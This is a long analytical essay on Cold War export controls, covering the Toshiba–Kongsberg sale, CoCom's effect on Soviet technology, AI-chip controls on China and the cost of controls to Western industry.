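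### Did the machines make submarines quieter?

Navies find submarines mainly by listening for them, and a badly shaped propeller is noisy. Members of Congress heard that the Toshiba machines had cut the noise of Soviet submarines to a twentieth of its earlier level. One Pentagon official estimated that the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development and that the United States would have to spend $25 billion to $30 billion to recover its advantage. Other estimates collected by King's College London vary too widely to be much use, from $1 billion to $100 billion.

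The dates make the strongest version of the claim hard to accept. This table lists the delivery dates alongside Wicken's dates for the new submarine classes.

| Year | Propeller machines in Soviet yards | New submarine classes |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–76 | French five-axis machines with Kongsberg controllers | |
| 1981 | | Oscar |
| 1982 | | Kilo |
| 1983 | First two nine-axis Toshiba machines, by December | Typhoon |
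| 1984 | Other nine-axis machines; four five-axis machines by late in the year | Sierra |
| 1985 | | Delta IV, Mike, Akula |

In 1985 Norway's chief of defence said the Soviet Oscar, Typhoon, Sierra and Akula classes were quieter than older submarines. The Oscar appeared two years before the first Toshiba machine was running, and the Typhoon and Sierra came too early for the machines to have influenced their design. The machines could still have made propellers for the later classes or replacement propellers for older boats. American politicians said a noisy submarine had gone into port and come out much quieter. If the story is true, a new propeller could explain the change, but so could other repairs.

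American officials were not sure which machines had made the Soviet submarine propellers. By June 1987 some thought the five-axis machines had made them and the nine-axis machines had made propellers for aircraft carriers. That would move the earliest date the machines could have affected the submarines to 1984.

Norwegian defence researchers thought that many small improvements had been halving Soviet submarine noise every three years since the late 1960s. At that rate, noise would fall to a twentieth of its level in about 13 years without any sudden advance. Wicken infers from Norwegian military assessments that more of a nuclear submarine's detectable noise came from its machinery, which a milling machine could not make quieter, than from its propeller.

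John Lehman, the US Navy secretary until 1987, put much of the blame on John Walker, an American naval officer who had spied for Moscow for 17 years. Walker's ring had revealed how the United States tracked submarines. The two explanations are compatible. Wrubel argues that the spying showed the Soviet navy how easily the Americans could hear its propellers and prompted the search for better machines.

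The most plausible case against the sale is that it helped the Soviet Union make quiet propellers in quantity. American and Norwegian experts thought Soviet workers could already finish a good quiet propeller by hand, as American workers still largely did. But handwork was slow, and the Soviet navy had around 300 submarines. Automatic machines would have let it fit quiet propellers across the fleet sooner. The sale may therefore have shortened the West's advantage by some years without giving the Soviet Union any new knowledge about propellers.

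Some of the people making the larger claims also had other reasons to make them. The CIA officer recalls that many in the Defense Department used and leaked the agency's information to argue for sharp increases in spending on submarines and submarine detection. Some members of Congress used the information against Japan, which already had a large trade surplus with the United States. These motives don't make the intelligence wrong, but they are good reasons to distrust the highest damage figures.

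### What Congress imposed

The Senate first responded with an amendment by Senator Jake Garn that would have banned imports from Toshiba Corporation, Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk and all their affiliates for two to five years. Wrubel writes that Congress incorporated the amendment into the trade act of August 1988, but the final terms, in U.S. Congress' *Public Law 100-418* (1988), were much milder for the parent companies.

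| For three years | Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg Trading | Toshiba Corporation and Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk |
|---|---|---|
| Sales to the US government | Banned | Banned |
| Imports into the United States | Banned | Still allowed |

Toshiba could therefore keep selling televisions and computers to American consumers. The law also exempted spare parts, routine servicing, essential components for American products, contracts made before 30 June 1987, and defence goods that the United States could not get elsewhere. Large American companies, including IBM and General Electric, had lobbied against a wider ban because they depended on Toshiba's parts. The import ban on Kongsberg Trading cannot have had much effect, since Norway had closed the company 16 months earlier. A separate measure, summarised in Justia's *Section 2410b*, stopped the Defense Department from buying Toshiba products to resell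 in military shops, except for microwave ovens made in the United States.

How harshly to treat the parent company, Toshiba Corporation, depended partly on what it had known. In August 1987 the CIA told the White House and the State Department that it had "strong—but not conclusive" evidence that the parent had committed a separate offence by passing microelectronic technology to Eastern Europe since at least 1979. Japan denied it. Colin Powell, then a senior White House security official, reportedly left a briefing unconvinced. Administration officials pressed the CIA to revise its assessment. Members of Congress used the evidence to argue for sanctions, but the act cites only the milling machines.

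President Reagan's administration opposed mandatory sanctions throughout. In a statement of 18 September 1987, it said the main problem was weak national control systems, which allied governments had to repair (Reagan Library, 1987). The State Department added in its papers that sanctions would invite retaliation and make the allies less willing to cooperate. Governments would have less reason to investigate their own companies if doing so led to American penalties. Fixed rules would also prevent the president from weighing the harm to American interests, and could show exporters how far they could go without being penalized.

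Norway published its damaging police report partly in the hope of avoiding sanctions, but Congress punished Kongsberg anyway. The act did give governments a better incentive for the future, because good enforcement could protect their innocent parent companies. It required sanctions of two to five years for later violations that substantially strengthened Soviet forces in critical areas. These would include an import ban on the parent company, but a parent that had not knowingly broken the rules would be exempt if its government had an effective control system.

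Japan's behaviour supports the case for pressure. It denied the sale while American officials complained in private, and acted once the affair was public and Congress was threatening its trade. Stephen Bryen, the Pentagon official in charge of technology security, later credited American anger with a "tremendous change" in Japan's attitude. Japan changed its law 11 months before Congress passed the sanctions, so the reform could have been a response to the threat of sanctions but not to the sanctions themselves. The MATCH Act's supporters hope for the same sequence, with allies acting before the deadline. Norway began to investigate seriously after seeing the evidence in Paris, which gives some support to the case for persuasion.

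### One case or a pattern?

The affair is a good example of Lind and Mastanduno's complaint that controlled goods got through anyway. Wolf and Weinstein could reply that the case shows why their proposed regime would require each member to pay for enough licensing and enforcement staff. Neither argument is strong if Toshiba and Kongsberg were unusual.

The Toshiba–Kongsberg case was unusual in that the machines were exceptionally large and the Soviet buyers had found a Norwegian division desperate for orders. Companies caught in a scandal are not a fair sample of exporters, and nobody counted how many other firms had told the truth. Even at Kongsberg, the clearest violations involved only about one in eight of the controllers that the police examined.

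The sellers did little to hide the fraud. They shipped the machines without the usual detour through a third country, and their engineers went back to the shipyard several times. A technically trained inspector could have caught it by comparing one machine with its licence, or by visiting the supposed power utility. A registry like the one Galeev and Sastry want for AI chips would have helped only if somebody had also checked that the entries were true.

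Governments that look harder for illegal exports find more of them, so the number of detected violations does not by itself show how common violations are. After the United States tightened enforcement in 1982, it uncovered 2,851 attempted illegal exports, worth $177 million, in little more than two years. Norway and Japan had looked much less, so their cleaner records before 1987 are weak evidence that their exporters were more honest.

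The French sales are better evidence of a wider problem. In April 1988 French authorities disclosed the arrest of four people in a case involving Forest Line. The company had allegedly used fraudulent licence applications to sell the Soviet Union heavy milling machines that could make aircraft fuselages and jet engine turbine blades. The sales continued until at least 1986, according to sources cited in the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Probing Illegal Exports to Soviet Union*. Bryen, without naming the company, called the case "even a bigger one" than Toshiba. The allegations had not yet been tested at trial. The 1988 act named no French company, and its rule for future violations did not apply to these earlier sales.

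By then France was no longer as lenient as it had been in 1976. Wicken describes its controls in the early 1980s as the strictest in Western Europe, after French intelligence obtained a Soviet report on the military use of Western technology. If the allegations were right, a company could still evade strict controls and export prohibited machines by describing them falsely on a form.

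## Whether denial slowed the Soviet Union and whether it slows China

A leaky embargo may still be worth having, depending on whether its supporters want to stop a rival from acquiring a capability at all, delay the acquisition by some years, or only make it more expensive. People who disagree about whether CoCom worked are often judging it by different goals.

The Soviet Union remained a dangerous military rival for four decades despite CoCom, as Lind and Mastanduno point out in *Hard Then, Harder Now*. The embargo probably delayed some Soviet progress and made some of it more expensive, but the size of the delay is hard to establish.

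### Four estimates

Lind and Mastanduno cite four judgements of the embargo's effect. Three of them come from officials with some stake in the answer.

| Who | Judgement | Basis | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philip Hanson, economist | The embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military progress | Study of how the Soviet Union acquired Western technology | An academic with no control programme to defend |
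| Maurice Mountain, 1978 | Controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of about two to five years | An official's estimate | Directed the Pentagon's export control work |
| CIA, 1982 | Weak enforcement let the Soviet Union catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits | Intelligence on Soviet acquisitions | Was warning the public about Soviet theft |
| Pentagon, 1980s | The American lead in microelectronics fell from 10–12 years to 4–6 between the mid-1970s and mid-1980s | KGB papers code-named Farewell | Wanted tight controls |

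Only Hanson answered the question directly, and he gave no number. Mountain put the American lead at two to five years and thought the controls had contributed to it. Some of that lead surely came from American companies being better at making chips, so the controls accounted for only part of it. The CIA and the Pentagon were estimating how much harm the leaks had done, not how much good the embargo did.

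The two Pentagon figures are also hard to reconcile. If the lead was 10 to 12 years in the mid-1970s and shrank steadily over the next decade, it should have been roughly eight to ten years in 1978, when Mountain put it at two to five. Electronics is a broader category than microelectronics, which may explain part of the difference. Analysts also measure the lead by matching a Soviet product with an American one and counting the years between them, so choosing different products can change the answer a good deal.

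Taken literally, the Farewell estimate means that Soviet microelectronics made about sixteen years' progress in ten. The Pentagon attributed this to the Soviet effort to acquire Western technology. It did have the KGB's own records, supplied by an engineer from the directorate responsible for that effort. Those records could show what Soviet agents had collected, but not how far Soviet engineers would have got without it.

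### How the Soviet Union got the goods

The KGB set up that directorate, known as Directorate T, in 1963. By the early 1980s, about a thousand KGB agents around the world were trying to steal foreign technology. Some 60 people at the Soviet consulate near Silicon Valley sought chips and chip designs, and another hundred agents worked from the embassy in Tokyo. The KGB placed people in Western firms, bribed customs officials and created front companies to buy goods under false pretences. Galeev and Sastry cite two operations that they say directly helped Soviet missile and aerospace design: a ring that smuggled semiconductor equipment from 1977 to 1980, and the diversion of an American VAX computer in 1983.

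In 1982 John McMahon, the CIA's deputy director, said that the Soviet Union had obtained about 75 percent of its militarily significant Western technology through intelligence operations. That figure included information that the intelligence services had collected openly, so not all of it was stolen. Soviet specialists also learned from published research, conferences and scientific exchanges.

Many goods left the West under licence. GAO's *Details Of Certain Controversial Export Licensing Decisions Involving Soviet Bloc Countries* (1983) covers seven American licences and one allied sale that Washington had stopped opposing. In seven of the eight cases, officials recognised the military risk but approved the sale, often after trying to reduce the risk.

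In the remaining case, the licensing officials did not notice the risk. In 1970 the United States licensed five systems for analysing seismic data, which the Soviet Union wanted for oil exploration. Each contained an array processor, a type of computer that could also help find submarines. The US Naval Research Laboratory had noticed this use almost as soon as the processors appeared in 1967, but the officials never asked defence researchers for comments. The United States did not add the processors to its control list until eight years after the first one reached the Soviet Union.

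The clearest evidence of how controls affected prices comes from Poland. In March 1972 President Nixon withdrew American objections in CoCom to allied sales of chipmaking technology to Poland, which wanted to mass-produce integrated circuits for televisions and calculators. American officials suspected that the foreign firm that won the contract had passed on American equipment without permission. A senior Polish official later told a visiting American team that Poland had acquired some of its equipment illegally. The Poles said they would have preferred to buy directly from American firms rather than secondhand at possibly twice the price. They added that they could get any equipment they really wanted despite CoCom.

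This may have been partly a boast to improve their bargaining position. Still, paying double for a machine is a real cost, and judged by that goal alone, the embargo arguably had some success in Poland.

### The Bryant machines and the Kama River plant

In 1972 the Commerce Department let an American company sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings. The department had revoked licences for similar machines in 1961 because of their military uses. Officials reviewing the 1972 application knew that the machines would probably ease a Soviet military shortage of such bearings, and an interagency committee had unanimously recommended refusal four months before the approval. GAO does not name the company, but the sale appears to be the one by Bryant Grinder that Lind and Mastanduno think probably improved Soviet missile guidance.

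That recommendation reached the White House just before Nixon visited Moscow. After his return, officials reconsidered the case, arguing that the Soviet Union could buy comparable machines elsewhere. A Commerce Department technician visited a Swiss company that had reportedly sold grinding machines to the Soviets, watched American and Swiss models working side by side, and concluded they were equally good. The Defense Department withdrew its objection without ever addressing whether the Swiss could be persuaded to stop selling. Nixon's stated policy also ruled out using foreign competition to justify a sale that would contribute significantly to Soviet weapons.

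If the technician was right, a refusal might have lost an American company the order without delaying Soviet missiles much. Switzerland was outside CoCom, and an attempt to control the machines through the committee had already failed. But seeing one comparable machine did not show that the Swiss could have delivered as many as quickly. The Soviet armed forces already had some precision bearings but not enough, so their most likely gain was in quantity, as with Toshiba's propeller machines.

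The Kama River truck plant also received American equipment because officials expected other countries to supply the plant if the United States did not. In 1972 the United States licensed five advanced milling machines for the plant, including the first embargoed goods it had approved for the project. Nobody visited a foreign supplier this time, and some of the evidence of foreign competition came from the company applying for the licence. In 1975 the United States approved a large computer to run the plant's foundry.

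Officials worried that the Soviet Union would use the computer for weapons research. A task force led by the Defense Department drew up ten safeguards, including several years of monitoring by the American company's staff. The company refused to let its employees collect records of computer use, because the Soviet authorities might charge them with spying. The task force settled for monthly reports from a representative of the plant, countersigned by the company. GAO could not check whether the final licence included all the safeguards, because the Commerce Department could not find the document.

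The safeguards were meant to ensure that the computer was used only for making trucks, but Soviet units took those trucks into Afghanistan four years later. Officials had focused on preventing diversion, even though the trucks themselves were useful to an army. Refusing the equipment might have delayed the trucks, but only if West German, Italian and other suppliers had also refused.

### Why planned industry made poor use of it

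Soviet organisations often competed for the same imported machine. Galeev and Sastry describe a case from the Soviet archives in which a truck plant, military factories, the state tourism agency and the Olympic Committee all pursued the same IBM computer. Ministries also asked several intelligence agencies for identical equipment. This competition raised prices, and nobody made sure that the machines went where they would be most useful.

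Soviet factory managers had little reason to risk new technology. They had to meet production quotas, and installing an unfamiliar process could stop the line for weeks. If it worked, they had no competitors to take customers from. They also had trouble getting parts that no existing supplier made, because Soviet industries had few direct connections with one another. Hanson found managers so reluctant to work things out for themselves that one group of British exporters had to rewrite an instruction to open a valve, specifying both hands and the number of turns.

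Copying was slow as well. The historian Chris Miller argues that by the time Soviet engineers had reproduced a Western production plant, the technology had advanced. Even a sample of a product might not be enough to reproduce it. In a 1978 case in GAO's files, American officials heard that the Soviet Union already had a protective coating for engine parts but did not know how to make it. They licensed a company to export the technical data and revoked the licence after the invasion of Afghanistan, but by then the company had handed over all the data.

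The Soviet armed forces were better at using technology than the rest of the economy because they had first claim on money, equipment and scientists. This may explain how Soviet microelectronics could have gained on the West while much of civilian industry fell behind. It also means that stories from civilian industry, such as those about valves in a chemical plant, are a poor guide to missile production.

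### Why the embargo's effect is hard to separate

Lind and Mastanduno conclude that the Soviet Union was "thwarted less by CoCom than by itself". They may be right, but the embargo and central planning operated together for four decades, so there is no period of Soviet planning under free trade in technology to compare with the CoCom years.

The Soviet chemical industry is a partial comparison. It had Western equipment but kept depending on imports, which suggests that central planning could hold an industry back even when the West was willing to sell. The embargo may still have made a difference in electronics, which changed faster and mattered more to the armed forces.

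Planning and the embargo also changed each other's effects. A factory that could not copy a machine had to keep buying replacements, so an export refusal hurt it more than it would have hurt a capable engineering firm. But refusing a computer to a ministry that would have left it idle did almost no damage. Estimating the two effects separately and adding them would miss both possibilities.

A researcher could make some progress using the records of individual Soviet ministries, most usefully by comparing how long similar technologies took to enter production when the West sold them freely, when agents obtained them illegally, and when the Soviet Union had to develop them itself. Until someone does this, the evidence can't support a verdict much firmer than Hanson's "probably."

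### What China can make

According to CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel*, the controls on China are mainly about AI and only secondarily about semiconductors. They aim to widen the American lead in computing power by slowing its growth in China and speeding it up in the United States. A larger Chinese chip industry would not by itself mean the controls had failed, as long as the gap kept widening.

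Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, would add only about 1 to 2 percent as much computing power as the United States in 2026, based on estimates that Feith, of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, used in testimony that June. Measured in equivalents of the B300, an advanced Nvidia AI chip, the estimates were about 6.89 million for American production and between 62,000 and 160,000 for Huawei's.

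The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* uses deliberately generous projections for Huawei of 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. The 2025 figure is double the 400,000 that Huawei was reportedly aiming for, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Even on these projections, Huawei's output, measured in computing power, would fall from 5 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 percent in 2027, because Nvidia's chips were improving and its production was growing.

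China's total computing power is much closer to America's than these figures suggest. In Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, published in November 2026, the writer Dan Wang put American capacity at about seven times China's, which makes China's about 14 percent of America's. Other Chinese companies also make AI chips, and a total built up over years can't be compared directly with one year's output. But much of the difference between the two measures is probably foreign chips that Chinese firms bought legally, stockpiled or smuggled in. Some of Huawei's own supply may also have been foreign, since Galeev and Sastry report that TSMC may have made millions of controlled chips for it.

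Chinese firms have also stockpiled chipmaking equipment. SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer, could not buy the most advanced lithography machines, so it bought more of the older deep ultraviolet machines. Lind and Mastanduno report that it used them to make more advanced chips than many people expected, though a smaller share of its chips worked than of TSMC's. Huawei is building its own lithography machines at a research centre with 30,000 employees, many of whom came from leading foreign equipment makers.

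The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* reports that Chinese spending on chipmaking equipment rose by more than 53 percent in early 2025, while total chip investment fell slightly. The increase could mean that a domestic industry was growing or that companies were stockpiling foreign machines before the next restriction. Chinese firms still could not build the most precise equipment themselves.

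Memory may now be a tighter limit than processors. The analyst firm Futurum estimates that each Huawei Ascend 910C chip needs eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and that their supply determines how many Ascends Huawei can ship. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* places the Chinese memory maker CXMT about one product generation behind South Korea's SK Hynix, shipping in 2026 what SK Hynix shipped in volume in 2024. Futurum expects China to have a chance to catch up around 2028. If that is right, Huawei's low output in 2026 is weak evidence of what it will produce in 2030.

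### Higher costs

Chinese companies can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimated that matching 100,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips might take 300,000 Ascend 910Cs. The larger cluster would use more electricity and be harder to run, partly because Nvidia's software and networking were better. Supplying the extra electricity may be one of the easier problems for China to solve. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) ranks China ahead of the G7 and its partners in energy, though far behind in semiconductors.

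AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* tentatively estimates that the controls made computing about 60 percent more expensive for Chinese companies. An increase of that size would not stop a determined government, but it could matter a great deal to a start-up with a limited budget for experiments.

But Chinese AI labs are also short of money. Chan told a House committee on China in April 2026 that limited capital and American chip controls were both holding them back. Alibaba planned to spend $53 billion on AI over three years, while Microsoft had spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. This is a milder version of the Soviet problem. China would lack some of the computing power it needs even if Nvidia could sell it anything, and the higher price of computing makes the shortage of money worse.

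### Two futures for the computing gap

Rhodium Group estimates the American lead in computing power under two policies, with figures for 2027 and 2030. The figures are ratios, and the Chinese total in each includes computing power that Chinese firms rent.

| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
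| Strict enforcement | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

The transactional policy lets Chinese firms rent computing power through American cloud companies. Under strict enforcement, the United States enforces controls on renting and smuggling, and withdraws the licences that let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. Rhodium thinks either policy would first have to close the existing routes for smuggling and unregulated renting.

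Under the transactional policy, China would have 20 percent as much computing power as the United States in 2030 if its chip production grows slowly and 33 percent if it grows quickly. Under strict enforcement, it would have 6 percent and 20 percent, respectively. Fast growth adds about 14 percentage points under either policy, and the looser policy adds about 14 points at either growth rate, so American policy and China's success at making chips would matter about equally by 2030. In 2027, policy would matter more because Chinese factories would have had less time to expand.

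The two matching five-to-one results set a threshold for Huang's argument. Selling would leave the United States further ahead in 2030 only if controls sped up Chinese chip production by more than the full difference between slow and fast growth. The scenarios vary policy and chip growth separately, so they do not measure how much policy affects chip growth.

There are other reasons for caution. The ratio could count a chip twice, once on each side, if a Chinese firm rents it in an American data centre. The ratio also measures hardware, not how well anyone uses it. Strict enforcement is a lot to assume, given the smuggling that Nanos and colleagues describe. Rhodium itself thinks the most likely outcome is an inconsistent mix of the two policies, because fear of Chinese retaliation and shifts in who has influence in the White House keep Washington from committing to either.

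### Does scarcity speed innovation?

Lind and Mastanduno suggest that controls might be helping China by forcing its companies to be inventive. Chinese developers have written more efficient code, combined different types of chips and linked many weaker chips into large clusters. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that experts compared with OpenAI's. DeepSeek had reportedly trained it on far fewer and less advanced chips.

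These are real achievements, but an American lab that learns the same efficient training methods can apply them to a much larger cluster. Scarcity would narrow the gap only if Chinese labs kept finding savings that their competitors could not copy, or if extra chips stopped being very useful. The Soviet Union endured scarcity for decades and mostly got better at smuggling and copying, so shortages don't guarantee invention, though they may encourage it in firms that compete with one another, as Chinese firms do.

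Huang makes a stronger version of the argument, that controls give Chinese chipmakers a protected home market. One side in CSIS's *Do Export Controls Erode the United States’ Lead—Or Protect It?* likewise called the controls a "self-inflicted wound".

FDD's *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) answers that Xi Jinping's drive for technological self-reliance and Project 909 are both older than the American chip controls. The controls therefore probably didn't create the policy, but they could still have made Chinese companies more willing to follow it. A private company that can buy Nvidia chips has less reason to struggle with Huawei's, even if Xi wants it to use Chinese ones.

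The Institute for Progress, a think tank, replies more convincingly that Huawei cannot meet existing demand because controls on chipmaking equipment limit its production, so more customers would not let it make many more chips. China could also create demand for Huawei by telling companies to buy from it. But this reply depends on the equipment shortage lasting. Once Chinese toolmakers and memory companies catch up, the years of guaranteed customers and government money could begin to have an effect.

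Researchers should be able to test some of this for AI models by comparing how quickly Chinese and American labs reduce the computing power needed to reach the same performance. If Chinese labs improved faster each time the controls were tightened, and American labs did not soon catch up, that would be good evidence for the scarcity argument.

The best test for chips would compare Chinese plants that lose access to foreign equipment with similar plants that can still buy it. If the first group switched to Chinese tools sooner and its output recovered within a few years, the controls would have sped up the industry they were meant to hold back. If output stayed low, denial would be working much as its supporters claim. Huawei's total sales alone would not settle the question, since they could rise because of better factories, looser controls or a stockpile of imported parts.

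Even good evidence about chips would not settle whether a delay was worth having. Wessner (2026) argues in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China but cannot secure a lasting American lead. Dylan Patel, a co-author of *No Red Flags*, goes further. In a remark quoted by ICLE, a law and economics think tank, he says China will win in the long term because of the restrictions, "unless AI does something in the short-term". Anthropic and Huang disagree about the same question of timing.

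## What the controls cost Western industry

The best-known estimate of the cost of Cold War export controls is in *Balancing the National Interest*, a 1987 National Academies panel report on the American system. William Finan, a consultant to the panel, calculated that the controls cost the United States $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs in 1985, or $17.1 billion including the knock-on effects in the rest of the economy.

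The number soon became famous in a slightly wrong form. The Christian Science Monitor's *Battle once again joined over US limits on high-tech exports*, for example, reported $9.3 billion in lost sales, but lost exports were only $7.3 billion of that total. The estimate was also meant to count only what American companies lost because US rules were stricter than the embargo CoCom's members shared.

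### How Finan reached $9.3 billion

Finan, in *Estimate of Direct Economic Costs Associated with U.S. National Security Controls*, added up six components.

| Component | Cost in 1985 ($ billion) | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Lost exports to Western countries | 5.9 | A 10 percent loss rate from one industry, adjusted for other sales |
| Lost exports to the Soviet bloc | 1.4 | An assumed American share of what allied firms sold there |
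| Companies' administrative costs | 0.5 | A survey of firms that used export licences |
| Reduced research spending | 0.5 | The share of lost revenue that firms would have spent on research |
| Refused licences | 0.5 | The value of applications refused that year |
| Lost profits | 0.5 | A typical profit rate on lost exports and overseas sales |

Nearly two-thirds of the total depends on what happened to analytic instruments, a category of scientific equipment. In April 1984 the Commerce Department stopped requiring licences for about half of the controlled types. Eight months later it required licences for many of them again. After adjusting for exchange rates, prices and foreign industrial production, the panel's analysts found that exports rose about 7 percent when the controls were lifted and fell 12 percent when they returned.

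Finan applied a rate of 10 percent to every kind of manufactured export sent under an individual licence to CoCom countries other than Canada. He raised the rate by about a quarter for most other Western countries. He halved it for bulk licences, which covered many shipments at once, and cut it to a tenth for goods that needed no application. He based these adjustments on interviews, questionnaires and his own judgement. Because all the rates are multiples of the first, starting with 7 percent would have reduced the $5.9 billion to about $4.1 billion, and starting with 12 percent would have raised it to about $7.1 billion.

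Finan saw no clear reason to think instruments were unusual. But laboratories can change suppliers more easily than airlines can, so the rate may be too high for some of the other industries.

The figure for the Soviet bloc is weaker. Western Europe and Japan sold the bloc about $16 billion of manufactured goods in 1985, while the United States sold well under $1 billion. Finan estimated that nine-tenths of the allied trade needed no individual licence, and assumed that American firms could have won a tenth of that. If he had counted only the trade that did need one, his estimate of the loss would have been $0.1 billion instead of $1.4 billion.

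The job-loss figure is the $7.3 billion of lost exports multiplied by 25,800 jobs per billion. Finan got $17.1 billion by doubling the value of lost exports and refused licences, tripling the lost research spending, and adding the results.

He thought the estimate was too low because it left out long-term damage to customer relations, small firms that never tried to export, and foreign products that lost sales because they contained American parts. It may well understate the business American companies lost, but it probably greatly overstates the cost to the country. It counts some of the money twice, since lost sales already include the profits and research budgets they would have paid for. The multipliers also make little allowance for workers and factories moving to other work.

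Elwell (2000), in *Export Controls*, a study for Congress, pointed out that the people and machines that would have made the lost exports usually make something else, only less efficiently. Drawing on studies of other trade restrictions, Elwell guessed that the economy loses between 5 and 35 percent of the value of the lost exports. For Finan's $7.3 billion, that would be $0.4 billion to $2.6 billion. Elwell allowed that controls might also slow long-run growth by discouraging innovation, which could cost far more, but considered this much less certain.

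### The shared embargo cost less than the American additions

Finan compared the existing system with one in which every CoCom country ran identical controls, so the comparison doesn't measure the cost of the common embargo. The National Academies' *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls* says that American exports would have risen by $3 billion to $4 billion if the United States had held the same share of the Soviet bloc's imports as of world trade in manufactured goods. The panel thought the United States was unlikely to reach that share, with or without controls. The bloc was short of hard currency, and Western Europe and Japan were closer and bought more of its oil and raw materials.

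In 1985, more than 60 percent of American exports went to CoCom members and less than 1 percent went to the Soviet bloc. A rule that slightly discouraged customers in allied countries such as West Germany could therefore cost American exporters more than losing the Soviet market entirely.

Several American rules did discourage such customers. The United States controlled 27 categories of dual-use goods that were not on CoCom's list, and it was the only member with re-export controls. Its licensing was also slow. Companies told the panel they waited an average of 54 days for an individual licence. The Commerce Department reported 27 days, but it started counting later and stopped earlier. Japan usually answered within two or three days if the goods were going to a Western country.

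In one of the worst delays, an American company waited 910 days for a licence to sell a $450,000 spectrometer to a medical research institute in Eastern Europe. It applied in March 1983 and needed the licence because the machine contained processors and disk drives that several countries made by the million. While it waited, a German competitor sold several similar machines to the Eastern bloc.

Much of this effort went into goods of little military importance. Ninety percent of licence applications were for sales to non-communist countries, and a third of those were for items that CoCom let its members sell even to the Soviet bloc without its approval. Finan argued that controls on such goods were the most costly and gave the least protection. Customers can buy ordinary products from someone else, but they often have to put up with the American paperwork to get the most advanced equipment.

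The panel also surveyed 170 companies, which together made about 28 percent of America's high-technology sales abroad. Of these, 52 percent reported losing sales in the previous year mainly because of export controls, and 38 percent had customers who said they would prefer a non-American supplier. These answers show that the problem was common, but not how large it was. Customers seldom explain why they chose a competitor, and a company that lost an order had a reason to blame the government.

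### The Pentagon and Heritage reply

Richard Perle, the assistant defence secretary whose office oversaw export controls, attacked the panel and its evidence. According to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*, he called the members "largely interested parties" and objected that they included officers of Hewlett-Packard and General Electric. But the chairman, Lew Allen, had led the Air Force and the National Security Agency. Another member, Bobby Inman, had helped start the move towards stricter controls in 1982 by releasing a CIA report on the loss of American technology to the Soviet Union.

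*Export Control Policy* (Hirsch, 1987) quotes Perle calling the panel's estimate of economic losses "complete rubbish". That was too harsh, but the estimate was certainly fragile. The panel offered it only as a frame of reference and said its recommendations did not depend on it.

The Heritage Foundation's *How Export Controls Defend the National Interest* (1987) argued that companies exaggerated their losses, since in 1984 the United States refused licences on national security grounds for less than 0.03 percent of its exports. This is a weak reply to the panel, because refused licences made up only $0.5 billion of Finan's total, and the count of refusals omits sales lost when a customer gives up after waiting three months.

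Heritage also compared the lost business with the cost of facing a better-equipped Soviet military. It cited a 1985 Pentagon study that put the cost to Western defence budgets at $20 billion to $50 billion a year. If that were right, the $9.3 billion in lost business would be much smaller than the added defence spending.

The panel could find no support for that range in the study's text. The study worked out an estimate only for 79 militarily important applications that the government had refused, from a pool of 2,000. It estimated that approving them would have forced the United States and its allies to spend an extra $7.3 billion to $14.6 billion over 13 years, or about $0.6 billion to $1.1 billion a year. It assumed that the Soviet Union had not obtained the technology some other way. The panel asked for the data behind the estimate, but the Pentagon did not provide it.

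Both sides were comparing the wrong numbers. The Pentagon study estimated the value of refusing direct sales to the Soviet bloc, though other CoCom members would presumably have refused many of them too. Finan mostly counted the cost of additional American rules on sales to friendly countries. Both sides needed to weigh that cost against the security the additional rules provided, which nobody estimated.

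Heritage thought American controls on re-exports accomplished a great deal, because allied governments did not police resales properly. The then-recent Toshiba case was evidence of lax enforcement. But as Hirsch pointed out, that sale involved foreign technology and did not involve American licensing officers. The case therefore supports stronger controls in Japan and Norway more than it supports American controls on re-exports.

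### Why American and European firms both felt cheated

American exporters complained that their competitors got faster licensing decisions and faced weaker enforcement. Foreign firms could also often ignore U.S. re-export rules, which were meant to apply worldwide but in practice mostly bound American companies. These companies and their foreign affiliates submitted about 90 percent of the re-export applications by value, and the National Academies concluded that independent foreign firms either did not know about the rules or did not take them seriously.

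French and West German firms suspected Washington of stalling their requests in Paris to win the orders for American companies. But American companies also waited a long time for licences, which suggests that slow administration caused the delays.

The panel accepted part of each complaint. It wanted some allies to do more to stop controlled goods from reaching the Soviet bloc, and it said American re-export rules signalled mistrust of allied governments. It proposed a "community of common controls", whose members would protect the goods equally well and so could trade them freely with one another. Wolf and Weinstein now propose much the same exchange with allies.

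### Avoiding American parts

Some customers responded to the American rules by buying from other countries, which the panel called "de-Americanization". European companies told the panel that they were changing suppliers because of the delays and, even more, because the pipeline sanctions had made the United States look unreliable. Hirsch reports that General Electric's Italian and West German licensees looked for other suppliers or began developing their own equipment after the sanctions. Caterpillar's share of its Soviet market fell from 85 percent in 1978 to about 15 percent in 1984, and most of the business went to Japan's Komatsu. The $9.3 billion figure includes none of that loss, because Finan excluded controls imposed for foreign policy reasons.

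American companies lost distributors as well. In 1985 the Commerce Department began requiring foreign firms that received goods under bulk licences to keep detailed records and accept American inspections. Over the next year, the exporters in the panel's survey lost 32 percent of these approved recipients. The new rules accounted for 40 percent of the departures, or about one in eight of all recipients. Most of the business continued under other licences.

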